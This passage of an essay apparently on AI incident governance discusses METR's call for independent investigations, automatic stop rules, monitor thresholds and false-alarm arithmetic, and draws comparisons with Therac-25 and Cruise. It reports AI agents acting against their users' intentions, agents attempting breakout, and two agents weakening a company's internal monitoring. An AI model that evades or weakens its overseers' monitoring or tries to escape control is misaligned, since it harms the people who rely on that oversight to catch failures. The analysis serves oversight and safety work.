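An outside investigator can examine a failure in a system they neither approved nor depend on selling. In 2026 METR, which studied the agents' behaviour in the July attack, called on AI companies to log all serious incidents and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Its report that May had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

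METR wants such an inquiry to establish what the agent did, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, including any training that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it. They would need a good deal of access to do this:

- the models themselves, so that they can try to reproduce the behaviour
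- complete records of what the agents wrote and did
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data for similar incidents

METR would also like developers to retrain models without certain data and compare the results. This would come close to testing the cause experimentally, but repeating a large training run is very expensive.

The first investigation fell well short of this proposal. Wijk and colleagues looked only at the week of the attack, so they could describe the agents' reasoning in detail, but they could not test which training had produced it or explain why staff let the tests continue. Their access also came from an agreement with OpenAI. METR has no legal power to demand records from a company that refuses, and it cannot halt anything.

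METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months, so it is too slow to stop a system in an emergency. It would be more useful as a condition for restarting. The internal rule would stop the system within the hour, and the company would not resume until outsiders had confirmed the cause and tested the remedy. The Therac-25 had a similar outside check, with the FDA repeatedly asking AECL for test results, but hospitals went on treating patients with the machine while they waited.

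### Missed alarms and false ones

An automatic stop rule can work as written and still miss a serious incident if people set the threshold too high. In October 2026, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's internal monitoring, and Mynavi News reports that neither incident was severe enough to stop work automatically. A scale that ranks incidents by the damage already done may rank a loss of monitoring too low, because the damage comes later, when another failure goes unseen. Regulators and outside investigators can also miss problems. California's regulators did not know the full story of the Cruise crash, and METR can study only the incidents that somebody has noticed.

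Lowering the threshold would catch more failures but produce more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a month, and in five of them the agent tries to break out. Its monitor catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless tasks. It will raise about 54 alerts a month, about 50 of them false. If staff can clear 40 of the false alerts within half an hour, they will pause the other 14 or 15 tasks, and about 31% of those pauses will be justified.

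Even with two wasted pauses for every useful one, pausing is worthwhile if it prevents the harm and a breakout would do more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a pause. Losing an hour of computing is trivial compared with a break-in at another company. The difference is smaller if the pause stops a whole training run. For a robotaxi, the pause may be the greater harm, because a false alarm can leave the car standing in traffic.

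False alarms also take up staff time, while much of the harm from missing a real one falls on strangers. Staff who have cleared 40 false alerts may start to clear the next one without looking closely, as the Therac-25's operators did when they pressed P to proceed. A company can watch for this by planting realistic test alerts and counting how many its staff dismiss.

There is very little evidence on whether stop rules reduce accidents. OpenAI built its new monitoring knowing how the July breach had happened, so its claim that the monitoring would have given early warning is little evidence of how it would perform in an incident nobody expects. Cruise's suspension prevented crashes by its driverless cars simply by taking them off the road, which is no evidence of whether the threat of suspension had made other companies safer.

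Comparing accidents before and after a rule is also misleading, because organisations usually adopt one after an exceptionally bad period. A company that averages two serious incidents a year will, by chance alone, have five or more in about one year in 20. If it introduces a stop rule after such a year, the next year has a 95% chance of having fewer than five incidents, even if the rule has no effect.

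A company could provide better evidence by introducing the rule at similar sites at different times, chosen by lot, and comparing the results. Researchers would need to record the accidents, the pauses, the share of pauses that proved justified and the failures that the rule missed. Serious accidents are rare, so the study might need many sites or several years to find an effect. Results on planted alerts and near misses would come sooner, although improvement in either would not prove that accidents had fallen.
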